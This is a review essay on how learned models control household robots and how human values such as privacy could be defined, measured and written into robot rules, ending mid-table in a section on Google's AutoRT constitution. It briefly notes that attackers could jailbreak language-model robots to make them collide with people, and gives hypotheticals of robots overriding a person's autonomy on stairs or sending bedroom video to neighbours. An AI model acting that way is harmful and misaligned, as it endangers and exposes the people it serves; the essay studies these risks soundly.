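# Robots that follow human values: definitions, robustness and sustainable learning

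## How learned models control robots, and where values enter

Embodied AI is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies systems that sense and act on the physical world through a body, usually a robot. For decades, engineers programmed robots to move along fixed paths, mostly inside factories. Newer robots run on learned models, which are neural networks trained on recorded examples to turn camera images and spoken requests into movement. These robots can work in homes, hospitals and streets, among people who may never have asked for them. Some researchers therefore want robots to complete their tasks in ways that give due weight to human values such as privacy, safety and autonomy.

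Suppose a home robot is told to carry laundry to the kitchen. The short route goes through a bedroom, where someone may be asleep or getting dressed, and the route along the hall takes longer. The instruction doesn't specify which to take. A considerate human helper would choose an appropriate route almost without thinking. The robot's choice depends on what its cameras pick up, which examples its model learned from and what its designers rewarded in training.

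### What counts as embodied AI

Authors define embodied AI differently. In *Embodied AI*, a policy paper on its risks, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) use the term for AI systems that are grounded in the physical world and learn through perception and action. They place these systems where classical robotics overlaps with agentic AI, software that pursues goals with some autonomy. Their definition includes driverless cars but excludes chatbots, which have no body, and many factory arms, which lack autonomy and reasoning. They admit that the term is partly marketing, used to set recent products apart from traditional robotics.

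Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *A Call for Embodied AI*, start from much the same idea of agents that act on their physical environment and learn from how it responds. They then extend it to anything that perceives, influences and learns from its surroundings, such as a network router that adapts to its traffic. Large language models fall short of this standard because their training is essentially static. Social media recommender systems come closer, since they pursue a goal (engagement) and learn almost entirely from their users.

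*Embodied Intelligence*, a Chinese review of the field by Zheng, Yang and colleagues, uses "embodied" to refer more to the whole process of interacting with and acting in an environment than to having a physical body. In their account, the body can operate in a physical or virtual setting, and their list of industries includes driverless cars, drones and industrial robots.

The table applies these definitions to some borderline cases. The papers do not discuss all of these cases, so several entries are interpretations of the definitions.

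| Definition | Driverless car | Factory arm on a fixed routine | Agent in a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perlo and colleagues | In | Out: no autonomy | Out: no physical world |
| Paolo and colleagues, narrow version | In, if it learns from driving | Out: does not learn | Out |
| Paolo and colleagues, broad version | In, on the same condition | Out | In |
| Zheng and colleagues | In | Unclear: they list industrial robots but ask for perception and decision | In |

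For questions about values, the useful distinction is between physical robots and simulated agents, because a simulated agent that walks in on a simulated sleeper disturbs nobody. Some of these definitions also seem to require that the robot keep learning after delivery. That matters less here, because a robot can still disturb a sleeping person even if its makers froze its model at the factory.

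### From camera image to motor command

The core of a learned robot is its policy, the function that maps what the robot observes to what it does. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write the policy as π(A | o). The observation o consists of the camera images, the instruction in words and readings from the robot's joints. A is an "action chunk", a short sequence of future movements that the model predicts in one pass.

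Many systems split robot control into layers. First, a neural network converts camera and joint-sensor data into a form the later layers can use. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text, may then choose the next step. Because it has learned from huge amounts of web material, it can connect "do the laundry" with baskets, doors and washing machines. In the Hi Robot system, a VLM takes open-ended requests and live corrections from the user and sends short subtasks in plain language to a second model, which moves the arms. Other planners send the lower layer a path drawn on the camera image or a picture of the place to reach.

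The second model is often a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns images and an instruction into robot movements. Developers usually build one by training a VLM further on robot data, much of it recorded while people steered robots by remote control. One well-known VLA, π0, learned from about 10,000 hours of such recordings. A VLA typically outputs a target position for the gripper, or a speed and a waypoint for the base, and a low-level controller converts these into motor commands. On a humanoid, that controller also has to keep the robot upright.

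Written out, with z for the plan, the layered version is a product of two policies:

π(A | o) = π_high(z | images so far, instruction) × π_low(A | current images, joint state, z)

The layers run at different rates. In GR00T N1, NVIDIA's humanoid model, the vision-language model runs ten times a second and the action module outputs 120 actions a second. NaVILA, a model that guides legged robots, processes about one frame per second while a separate walking policy controls the legs, so a robot moving at one metre per second travels about a metre between frames.

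Some systems use a single network instead of layers. RT-2, which introduced the term VLA in 2023, maps observations to actions this way, as do several of its successors. A newer approach does not use a VLA. In October 2026 Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon for robotics, a general-purpose model that controls robot arms by planning the task and then writing and running control code. Kadam and Parsa mention it but do not review it, because Google has published no details of the method.

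Training also needs some signal of what counts as good. Many VLAs learn this by imitation, which treats human demonstrations as correct. A reward function gives outcomes or actions a numerical score, and training adjusts the policy to raise that score. In robotics, reward-based training often follows imitation as a second stage. One such method, RECAP, gives the policy a measure of how much better than expected each action turned out. Its developers applied it to laundry folding, espresso making and box assembly, and it roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest of these tasks.

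### Where a value can get lost

Designers can fail to account for people in the bedroom when they set the robot's reward, before it starts moving. Suppose they give 10 points for a delivered basket and subtract 0.1 for every second. Walking through the bedroom takes 20 seconds and earns 8 points, while the 45-second detour earns 5.5. Training will favour the bedroom route whether or not anyone is in the room.

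Real scores have the same gap. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in simulated housework, scores each attempt by the share of goal conditions that hold at the end. Two runs that end in the same state within the time limit get the same score, even if one was careless. Imitation needs no explicit score, but the robot learns the demonstrators' habits. If they recorded their laundry runs in a test flat where nobody sleeps, the robot learns no difference between a bedroom and a corridor.

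Paolo and colleagues are more hopeful about this stage. They argue that embodied systems should be easier to align with human values, because people can adjust an agent's goals more easily than they can edit the enormous datasets behind a language model, and because people have long practice at this from raising children and training pets. They grant that such systems would still need oversight. The argument has two weak points. Current VLAs learn mostly from data, so they have the same editing problem. Recommender systems, which the paper describes as close to embodied, already had a clearly defined goal, engagement, and Paolo and colleagues concede that pursuing it can feed addictive behaviour.

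Once the robot is moving, it may still fail to detect the sleeper, and no later layer can protect a person whom the system has not registered. A person under a duvet is hard to see, and a closed door hides them completely. According to Kadam and Parsa, most VLAs take in only the current moment, so a robot that saw someone go to bed ten minutes ago may have no record of it. Navigation models more often keep some history.

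The planner can use general knowledge about people. A VLM's training data includes a great deal about bedrooms and privacy. It outputs its plan as text or a visible path, so a person or a second program can inspect the plan before the robot moves. A single network that maps pixels directly to motion does not allow this check, and it may also have less of this general knowledge. *Show-Harness* (2026) argues that refitting a model to one robot's motor signals reduces its broad knowledge to an opaque mapping from sensing to movement, though the paper favours a rival design that keeps the VLM above the motor level. VLA developers try to prevent this loss, for example by continuing to mix web data into the robot training or by using "knowledge insulation", which stops the training of the movement module from overwriting the VLM.

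A robot may not follow its plan, even when the plan is good. The low-level policy usually receives the model's internal representation of the images and the instruction as well as the plan. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) points out that ordinary training, which only minimises the average error on the examples, does not force the policy to base its behaviour on the plan. So a planner could output "go by the hall" while the policy reproduces the shorter route from most demonstrations. The hallway example is an extrapolation from the paper, which works with planned waypoints for a robot's configuration and gripper. But Kadam and Parsa report a similar problem with instructions, which many VLAs largely ignored in one benchmark that deliberately altered the test scenes.

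The lowest-level controller can hold a speed limit, keep a distance from obstacles, and stay out of an area marked on a map, but it does not represent any area as a bedroom. The American company 1X already promises that owners of its home humanoid, NEO, can mark places the robot must not enter, such as the bedroom or the bathroom. *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, points out that the robot never enters a barred room, so it will not clean that bathroom either. For the laundry, a ban protects the sleeper completely but imposes the detour on every trip, even when the whole family is out. The household presumably wants something in between, which requires a judgement about who is in the room that a marked map cannot provide.

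### What a body changes

Chatbots also mishandle values, but robots differ partly in the harm they can do. Perlo and colleagues list hitting, cutting and bumping among the things that embodied systems can do to people, on purpose or by accident. In their example of an accident, a humanoid fails to work out that a full glass of milk on a tilted table will fall and break. Speakers at a workshop on embodied intelligence, summarised in *AI Standards for Global Impact* from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, drew the same contrast between digital outputs, which someone can reverse, and actions with direct physical effects. Nobody can undo waking a sleeper or scalding a hand the way a user can delete a bad paragraph.

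Researchers have shown that robots running on language models also inherit the models' weakness to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Perlo and colleagues warn that attackers could use jailbreaks to make robots collide with people.

Robots also have little time to decide. A chatbot can spend a minute on a hard question, but a robot in a doorway with a person coming towards it must choose quickly, even if it chooses to stand still. Large models often run on a remote computer, which adds delay. Kadam and Parsa describe a navigation system that handles this delay by pairing a large remote VLA with a small adapter on the robot. The system tolerates delays of up to six seconds, and among pedestrians it reached its goal without a collision in 85% of trials, which its developers report is well ahead of the strongest alternative. Remote human control also involves delay.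 Participants in the ITU workshop reported delays of two to three seconds when people steer robots across continents.

A chatbot mostly deals with the person typing, but a robot also affects people who never gave it an instruction. The sleeper in the bedroom may be a guest or a child, has accepted no terms of use, and is affected by an errand that somebody else ordered. Perlo and colleagues point out that a robot with cameras and microphones can go where there are no fixed cameras and record the people it meets without their informed consent. Being looked at by a machine as tall as an adult is also different from being near a household appliance. Speakers at the ITU workshop observed that people respond socially even to robots that weren't designed for social contact.

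### What these robots do in 2026

Service robots are common, but humanoids are still rare. In *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted almost 250,000 professional service robots and about 34 million consumer robots sold in 2025. Nearly half of the professional robots were for transport and logistics, and most of the consumer robots were mass-market household machines. The federation sampled 238 suppliers and did not scale its figures up to the whole industry. Sales of full-size humanoids came to about 7,000. Many of those do no productive work. The federation's secretary general told Reuters, for *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026), that the buyers were research institutions or companies that wanted to generate training data. Carmakers, among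 the keenest early customers, run pilots with a handful or a few dozen robots per plant.

Robots are getting better at housework, but from a low base. The BEHAVIOR Challenge sets 100 simulated chores, from switching on a radio to cooking a meal. The entry by Larchenko and colleagues placed ninth and fully completed 27.3% of its attempts. The team also let GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, control the robot through software tools on 14 of the chores. Astra averaged 0.639 on the contest's scale of 0 to 1, against 0.108 for the team's own VLA. This comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage, because the team chose those 14 chores after seeing the agent beat the VLA on them in trials. The chores were also simulated, so mistakes could not damage real objects.

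There is little evidence that humanoid robots work well in real homes. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, writes that NEO has impressive hands with touch sensing and force control but still lacks the reliable autonomy that everyday chores demand. SMARTmania describes an early press trial in which a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled all of the robot's movements. The robot took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. The International Federation of Robotics does not expect mass adoption of humanoids in private households in the near or medium term.

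The first buyers of 1X's NEO get a robot that does only basic jobs by itself. For other jobs, they can book a session in which a 1X employee in the United States sees the home through the robot's cameras and guides it through the task. The recording helps train the next version of the model. The owner chooses the time and must approve the employee's access. 1X also promises to blur any people in view, but SMARTmania notes that the blurring does not cover letters left on a table.

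## What it means for a robot to follow human values

"Value-following" does not seem to be an established term. Researchers mostly write about value alignment, the wider problem of making AI systems act according to human values, and they define it loosely. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers on the subject and found that definitions varied widely and were often shallow, and that some papers gave none.

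The closest published term is "value-aware". *Awareness in robotics* (2024) describes VALAWAI, a European project in which a value-aware system represents the values and norms that matter in a situation and uses them to make and justify decisions. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) cites a similar idea from Abbo and Belpaeme, whose value-aware robot understands human principles and prioritises them when it makes decisions. Both accounts concern the robot's internal workings, whereas the sleeper in the bedroom cares more about whether the robot opens the door. A robot can also seem value-aware without being so, and could still walk in on someone. The robot in *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* was designed to link pictures to human experiences to create the impression of an underlying belief system.

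### What counts as a value

Much of the computational work on values borrows from the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Four Settings and a Proposal*, Noriega and Plaza adopt his definition of values as beliefs that are tied to emotion, refer to desirable goals, apply across actions and situations, and serve as standards. People rank their values by importance, and the ranking guides their actions. Schwartz's original theory has ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranged them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite, so a person who puts power first will tend to give less weight to universalism. Privacy is not one of the ten, so a robot designer would have to derive it, probably from self-direction and security.

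One objection to Schwartz's list of ten values for all of humanity is that it flattens cultural differences. Cultures and individuals can rank the values differently, which partly answers the objection, but a ranking doesn't show whether two households mean the same thing by a value. In one household, privacy means that nobody opens a closed bedroom door. In another, relatives walk in and out all day, and privacy means that family matters stay in the family. A robot that only ranked privacy high would misjudge one of these households.

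In AI ethics, too, a shared label can hide substantial disagreement. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) discusses a review of 84 ethics documents. The review found convergence on five principles, including privacy, but substantial disagreement about what the principles mean and how to apply them. Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented among the documents' sources. The review covers ethics codes, so it is not evidence about Schwartz's surveys.

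Designers also need a way to recognise values in people's choices. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines values as criteria people use to choose, excluding those that are merely instrumental. Someone who shuts the bedroom door to keep the cat out has an instrumental reason. If they would still want it shut without a cat in the house, a value is probably involved.

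### A working definition and its limits

These ideas support a working definition in which a robot follows human values to the extent that its actions depend on what the affected people's values require in the situation, and give each value due weight against the task and other values. "Depend" means the robot would act differently if the relevant facts were different, for instance if the sleeper got up and left. The definition leaves open who sets the weights, which is the hardest part.

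Following human values differs from following instructions. When the laundry robot cuts through the bedroom, it does what the owner asked, but to the sleeper's detriment. *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (2022) makes the related point that a robot companion does not necessarily act according to other people's intents, let alone social values.

Physical safety is only one of several human values. A robot could cross a bedroom without touching anyone but violate the sleeper's privacy by filming them. A robot can also give safety too much weight. Someone recovering from a stroke may badly want to climb the stairs alone, and a robot that blocks the staircase protects them from a fall but overrides their autonomy.

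Satisfying the owner's preferences can also go wrong by harming someone else. Suppose the owner wants the robot to note what time the lodger comes home. The robot can satisfy that preference completely, but the lodger then loses some privacy without having any say.

Following norms, which are rules of conduct for a kind of situation, comes closer to following human values. *Awareness in robotics* describes norms as patterns of behaviour that groups design to satisfy their values. But a robot that knocks and opens the door in the same second obeys the norm of knocking without benefiting the person inside. And if the robot hears a heavy fall and then gets no answer to its knock, waiting in the corridor is wrong.

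A robot also does not have to be a moral agent to follow human values. *Acceptable Misalignment* (Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) takes its account of moral agency from the philosopher Kenneth Himma, who holds that a moral agent chooses to let moral standards govern its actions. Other people can therefore hold it accountable. A robot whose engineers trained it to stay out of occupied bedrooms may give privacy its due weight without having chosen to. If it fails, people will blame the manufacturer. A machine that did choose its own moral standards might decide that human privacy is unimportant.

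### What alignment can aim at

Gabriel distinguishes six possible targets for alignment. The objections in the table are his, and the laundry examples are added to illustrate them.

| Target | What the laundry robot does | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Takes the basket to the kitchen by any route | Too literal: people leave out most of what they care about |
| Expressed intentions | Also avoids damage, because the owner obviously meant that | The owner may intend something harmful or be misinformed |
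| Revealed preferences | Copies the owner, who usually cuts through the bedroom | People choose things that harm them, want to control others, and learn to expect too little |
| Informed preferences | Does what the owner would want on learning that a guest is asleep | A fully informed owner may still not care about the guest |
| Interests | Does whatever is best for the owner | An action can benefit someone without being right |
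| Values | Does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Someone has to decide which values, and whose |

Gabriel prefers values as the target, partly because principles can combine the other targets. For example, a robot might follow its owner's wishes unless that would harm someone else. Gabriel doesn't try to settle whether objective values exist. He argues that, in practice, developers can only align AI with people's beliefs about value, and that there are good reasons to do so whether or not those beliefs are objectively true.

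Iason Gabriel distinguishes minimal alignment, which ties a system to some plausible set of values and avoids unsafe outcomes, from maximal alignment, which ties it to the best values. A system can be safe and still be far from what people want. Barring 1X's robot from certain rooms, for example, is close to minimal alignment.

Gabriel also doubts that engineers can first solve the technical problem and then load whatever values they like. Reward-based training suits moral theories that maximise some good better than it suits theories based on rights. Rights, which seem to include privacy, are supposed to hold even when breaking them would do more good overall.

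### The case against preferences

Despite the objections in the table, most alignment methods in use aim at preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach "preferentist". Designers model people as roughly maximising a utility function, which scores every outcome by how much they prefer it, and build AI systems to maximise the same function.

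They first object that a preference contains very little information, because it ranks one option above another without giving the reason. Suppose an owner sends the robot through the hall instead of the bedroom ten times in a row. She may be protecting someone asleep in the bedroom or a new carpet there. If the sleeper leaves, the bedroom route becomes acceptable in the first case but not in the second, and the robot cannot tell from the ten choices which case applies. Concepts such as privacy and helpfulness carry over to new cases better than preferences do because they are "thick", meaning that they both describe and evaluate a situation.

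Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose modeling human decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately under each value, here privacy and speed. The person then weighs those evaluations against each other in light of the context, which may leave some options unranked, and finally decides.

Utility functions put every option on a single scale, but people sometimes cannot say which of two options is better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks poverty and a secure life without political freedom. Defenders of utility theory reply that an agent with gaps in its ranking might accept a series of trades that each look reasonable and end up worse off than it started, a problem known as the "money pump". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Thornley and by Petersen showing that an agent can avoid this if it refuses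 any option worse than one it has already turned down. So a robot could leave some comparisons open without becoming exploitable.

Preferences also depend on context and change over time. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for robust alignment, because they can be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adapted to bad circumstances.

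Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept preference methods for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, where people know how to trade quality against cost and a single score works well enough. The same probably holds for folding shirts, but not for moving around a home full of people. For broader systems, they would replace preferences with the standards of a social role, such as that of a good assistant. They argue that current training often does this already, because the people who rate a language model's answers mostly judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than report their own preferences.

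A drawback of the proposal is that it needs data that may be harder to find. Companies can record the preferences people reveal throughout the day, but it is less clear where data on what a good household robot owes a guest would come from.

### Calculating alignment

*Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) defines value alignment precisely enough to compute it. According to *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, this is an exception, as the literature usually neglects the mathematics.

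They describe the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to the next. For a given person and a given value, a number Prf(s, s′) between −1 and 1 records how much the person prefers the new state s′ to the old state s. A norm changes which transitions can happen. The alignment of norm n with value v is then the average preference over all the transitions that the norm allows:

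Algn(n, v) = Σ Prf(s, s′) ÷ N

The sum runs over every transition on every possible path, and N is the number of those transitions. A positive result means the norm is aligned with the value, and a negative result means it is misaligned. The formula scores norms, so applying it to a robot means treating the robot's behaviour as the product of a norm.

In a simple flat, the norm "use the shortest route" leaves the robot one path of three steps: from the landing into the bedroom, out to a back corridor, and on to the kitchen. The person considered here is asleep in the bedroom, and the value is privacy. Sierra and colleagues leave open how preferences should follow from the facts of a state, but in one of their examples they subtract the level before the step from the level after it. This example uses invented privacy levels of 1 when nobody intrudes and 0.2 while the robot is in the room.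 The right-hand columns assume that privacy recovers only to 0.4 afterwards, because the robot has seen the sleeper and may have kept the images.

| Step | Privacy at that moment | Change | Privacy, counting the past intrusion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing to bedroom | 1 → 0.2 | −0.8 | 1 → 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Bedroom to back corridor | 0.2 → 1 | +0.8 | 0.2 → 0.4 | +0.2 |
| Back corridor to kitchen | 1 → 1 | 0 | 0.4 → 0.4 | 0 |
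| Average | | 0 | | −0.2 |

In the simpler version, leaving the room cancels out entering it, so the bedroom route scores 0, the same as a route along the hall that disturbs nobody. This happens whenever the preference is a difference between two levels, because the middle terms cancel and only the first and last states count. The BEHAVIOR Challenge has the same gap, since it scores a chore by its final state.

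If the state includes the past intrusion, the route scores −0.6 ÷ 3 = −0.2. The norm "keep out of occupied bedrooms" scores 0, so it is better aligned by 0.2. Averaging over steps is still a problem, because the same intrusion in a 30-step errand scores −0.02, although the sleeper is just as disturbed. Sierra and colleagues call their equal weighting of steps an initial proposal and suggest that some states could count for more, which would help.

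They tested the definition on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players gain by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. The value was equality, and the norms were three tax rules: no tax, a flat tax of one third of all gains, and a progressive tax that took a larger share of larger gains. They defined four readings of equality and sampled 20,000 ten-round games for each comparison. Under the strictest reading, the progressive tax aligned best with equality whenever one player always made the same move and the other moved at random. Under two milder readings, the rules mostly tied.

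The result therefore depends on what someone means by "equality." For robots, this is partly an advantage, because two households with different ideas of privacy would get different preference numbers. A ranked list of values does not capture that difference.

### Three hard cases

A robot whose map leaves out the bedroom always goes by the hall, so the sleeper has perfect privacy. On those trips, it scores as well as a robot that takes the detour for the sleeper's sake. Under the working definition, it isn't following the value, because nothing about the sleeper affects its route, and the two robots will behave differently as soon as someone adds the bedroom to the map. The formula of Sierra and colleagues can also show that the privacy was accidental, but only if the person running the test includes paths through the missing door.

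A robot can give privacy plenty of weight and still walk into an occupied bedroom because it mistakes the person under the duvet for a heap of bedding. The formal definition handles this case badly because Sierra and colleagues assume a single explicit state of the world that is the same for every agent. The norm "keep out of occupied bedrooms" therefore keeps its good score, even though the robot has just broken it without detecting anyone. The working definition counts this as a failure to follow the value, since the robot's action depended on what its cameras registered and not on who was there. That may seem harsh on a robot with good priorities, but the sleeper needs actual privacy, and engineers can use the verdict to focus on the perception system instead of the robot's priorities.

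Finally, suppose two residents share a bedroom. One has epilepsy and wants the robot to look in every night, but the other does not want a camera in the room. Suppose the nightly visit scores +0.5 on safety for the first resident and −0.5 on privacy for the second. The simplest way to combine people's preferences that Sierra and colleagues mention is the arithmetic mean, which gives 0 here. A rule that nobody cares about would also score 0, so the mean does not distinguish a serious conflict from indifference.

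There are other ways to combine the numbers, and Sierra and colleagues leave the choice open. They acknowledge that judging values by their consequences eventually commits them to values that can be compared on a common scale, an assumption Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject. If Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right, the robot might have to leave the two options unranked and ask the residents to decide. A thoughtful helper might suggest a seizure sensor under the mattress, which a formula for ranking the existing options would not produce.

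### Whose values count

Neither resident in that example is obviously wrong, so the robot needs some basis for deciding whose values count and how much. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* discusses whether developers should consider only the user or also the preferences, goals and well-being of other people. Counting only the user is hard to defend for a home robot, because what it does also affects the guest and the child.

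Some existing methods leave these people out by design. Noriega and Plaza work mainly with online systems and assume three groups of stakeholders: the owner who commissions the system, the builder, and the users who enter it with an established identity. This is reasonable online, where everyone enters through an interface, but a robot can also affect people who never entered the system, such as a guest asleep in the spare room.

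Gabriel looks for fair ways to choose principles, rather than trying to find the true moral theory and program it. He argues that even someone who had found the true theory could not persuade everyone else by evidence and reason alone, and would end up imposing it. He considers three ways to choose principles fairly.

One approach is to build on principles that people from different traditions already accept, such as human rights. But human rights mostly govern how states treat individuals, so it is unclear what they require of a machine. Another approach is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose rules without knowing who they will turn out to be. If the members of a household chose rules for a robot without knowing who would be the owner, the guest or the child, they would probably keep it out of any bedroom where someone was asleep, except in an emergency. A third approach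 combines everyone's views through voting or some other formula. However, social choice theory shows that any rule for turning individual rankings into a consistent group ranking must violate at least one very mild condition of reasonableness.

The veil of ignorance seems to suit the home best, because guests cannot vote on rules set before they arrived. But it is only a thought experiment, so someone else has to imagine the guests' position, and for a mass-produced robot that will usually be the manufacturer.

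Asking people directly may not help much either. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* cites focus groups in which people were largely unaware that a social robot's behaviour might clash with their values, and so were unconcerned.

### The argument that teaching robots values will fail

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) examines the conditions under which misalignment tends to arise, leaving aside which values are correct. Van Lier and colleagues go further and argue that trying to align robots with human values is unlikely to succeed as a way of developing them ethically. They have in mind robots capable of open-ended learning, which set some of their own goals and pick up skills nobody planned.

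Van Lier and colleagues start from the premise that either the robot is a moral agent, or its developers give it a set of values, with rules of priority, broad enough to guide it in any situation it meets. The best reply is that this demands too much. On Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' account, a robot needs only the standards of its role, so a laundry robot doesn't need a view on capital punishment. Van Lier and colleagues themselves note that a robot's intended purpose limits the contexts in which it operates. The reply is weaker for a general-purpose robot, whose role could be almost anything.

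Next they reject the idea that a robot must be a moral agent to follow human values. Himma argued that building a moral agent would require something like artificial consciousness, which nobody knows how to create. It might also be wrong to use such a being as a tool, and its values might differ from ours. A defender of value alignment can accept all of this, because a robot can give privacy its due weight without being a moral agent.

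That leaves the set of values, where they see four obstacles. The first is authority: not everyone can take part in choosing the values, so some people's views will go unrepresented. The veil of ignorance partly answers this, because it depends on what people would agree to and doesn't require everyone to take part. But Gabriel wants principles that rest on actual agreement to come from an inclusive process that spans cultures, so the obstacle remains for those principles. The second is selection, since a short list leaves too much to interpretation and a long one contains conflicts. But people's own values conflict too, and considerate people manage, while a robot that leaves hard comparisons open can ask people about them.

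The third obstacle is that values change. Partly for this kind of reason, McKinlay and colleagues define alignment as an ongoing process, which can include updates. The last obstacle is technical, because a value, with all its background assumptions and exceptions, may be too complex to encode or teach in full. The best reply is from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who think language models may approximate the meaning of many evaluative concepts, although these models still handle complex combinations of concepts poorly. This obstacle is the hardest to dismiss for robots, because they also have to recognise a privacy problem through a camera.

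The four obstacles make full alignment very unlikely, but they don't prove van Lier and colleagues' conclusion that it is impossible in theory and in practice. They show only that an authority *might* not represent all views and that designers *might* leave out an important value. The more modest claim that incidents will keep happening is convincing, and the rest of the argument needs only that claim.

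The final premise is that closer alignment does not guarantee acceptable behaviour. For example, a robot could respect privacy for 999 nights and send a video of the bedroom to the neighbours on the next. The premise is true, but it shows only that alignment is insufficient. Developers could still have good reason to pursue alignment alongside other safeguards.

Van Lier and colleagues propose that developers ask when misalignment is acceptable. They compare the problem to designing a playground. Children will fall whatever the designer does, so the designer limits the height and softens the ground. The remaining risk must be limited, given how severe and reversible the harm is and how vulnerable the people exposed are. It must also be justified to those who bear it and reassessed as conditions change. Under their proposal, robots would work first in organisations such as hospitals and museums,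 where staff can phase out unwanted behaviour, and enter homes only afterwards. A company such as 1X, which already has household buyers for its humanoid, would have to show that its robot had passed through that stage.

During the organisational stage, though, the robot's learned behaviour must match the values and standards that a group of stakeholders has set. Someone must choose that group, and the group must choose the values, so the obstacles of authority and selection remain on a smaller scale. They may be easier to manage there, since a hospital, for example, knows who its patients and staff are, but the proposal still relies on aligning robots with human values.

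## Writing values into a robot's rules and objectives

After a household or manufacturer chooses privacy as a value, an engineer still has to put it in a form the robot's software can use. One option is to write it in advance into a formula that ranks the robot's actions, text that a language model reads before it plans, the score that training maximises, or a separate module that sets goals for the planner. Researchers have tried all four, on real robots or in simulation.

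### A formula for conflicting duties

*Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010), a Scientific American article by a computer scientist and a philosopher, describes Nao, a small humanoid robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. The Andersons believed Nao was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle. If a patient refuses the medicine, Nao can accept the refusal, remind the patient again later or email an overseer, usually a doctor.

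The robot has to balance three duties: to prevent harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. Philosophers call these prima facie duties, meaning that each one binds unless a stronger duty overrides it. The doctor enters when the medicine is due, how much harm missing it could cause and how soon, and how much good it should do and how long that benefit would take to disappear. The robot uses these entries to calculate how far each possible action satisfies or violates each duty, and it updates the figures over time.

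Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give the principle as a formula. Scores for preventing harm and for respecting autonomy run from −1 to 1, and scores for benefit run from −2 to 2. For each duty, the robot takes the score for notifying the overseer and subtracts the score for not notifying. It should notify if at least one of these conditions holds:

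- the difference in preventing harm is at least 1
- the difference in benefit is at least 3
- the differences are at least −1 for harm, −3 for benefit and −1 for autonomy

In one of their cases, keeping quiet violates the duty to prevent harm by one degree and respects autonomy by one degree, and notifying does the reverse. Notifying therefore scores 2 higher on preventing harm and 2 lower on autonomy, which meets the first condition, so the robot sends the email. If the medicine only made the patient a little more comfortable, notifying would score 2 higher on benefit, the same on preventing harm, and still 2 lower on autonomy. None of the conditions would hold, so the robot would accept the refusal.

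Anderson and Anderson's formula uses thresholds, not weights, although they write of weighing duties against each other. A difference of one degree in harm is enough to require notifying, however much this reduces autonomy. In a weighted sum, a large enough loss of autonomy could outweigh a small harm.

A learning algorithm, not the designers, set the thresholds, using cases in which ethicists agreed on the right answer. In an early version of the problem, the algorithm needed only four cases to find a principle that gave the agreed answer in the other 14 possible cases. The robot can also justify a decision by pointing to the condition that triggered it and the cases it was learned from, which few learned systems can do.

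The main weakness is that the method needs a small, well-defined problem. Nao chooses among a handful of actions, and a doctor tells it in advance how bad each outcome would be. No one gives a robot that information about the guest in the spare room. The formula also has no term for privacy, and adding one would require a new set of cases with agreed answers. Anderson and Anderson think machines should not decide on their own where ethicists disagree. That would probably rule out letting a robot decide whether to monitor a shared bedroom when one resident wants a nightly check for seizures and the other wants no camera.

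### Rules in plain language

Language models made it possible to give a robot its rules as ordinary text. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) call such a text a robot constitution in their paper on AutoRT, a Google DeepMind system that sent robots around offices and kitchens to collect training data. Over seven months, 53 robots in four buildings recorded about 77,000 attempts at tasks, with one person supervising three to five mobile robots at a time.

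At each stop, a vision-language model described the scene and listed the objects in it. A language model then proposed tasks based on the description and the constitution. Another prompted model used the constitution to either reject each task or assign it to a human operator, a scripted routine or a learned policy.

The constitution's foundational rules adapt the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction: a robot must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey orders unless that would cause harm, and must otherwise protect itself. Anderson and Anderson had already dismissed these laws as unsuitable, citing an Asimov story in which bullies order a robot to dismantle itself and the laws require it to obey. AutoRT's other rules are more practical. Some discourage tasks that involve people, animals, sharp or fragile objects, or electrical equipment. Others describe the robot's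 body. For example, it has only one arm, so it should not try to open a fridge and take out a drink.

Ahn and colleagues tested whether the rules made a difference by varying the prompts in five scenes containing things the robot should leave alone, such as lifelike toy animals, sharp items and people. The table shows the share of the resulting tasks that were both safe and feasible.

| Filtering step | Proposals from a prompt written to be unsafe | Proposals from a prompt without rules | Proposals from a prompt with the constitution |
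|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 27% | 18% | 70% |
| Filter without rules | 26% | 15% | 67% |
| Filter with the constitution | 87% | 57% | 83% |

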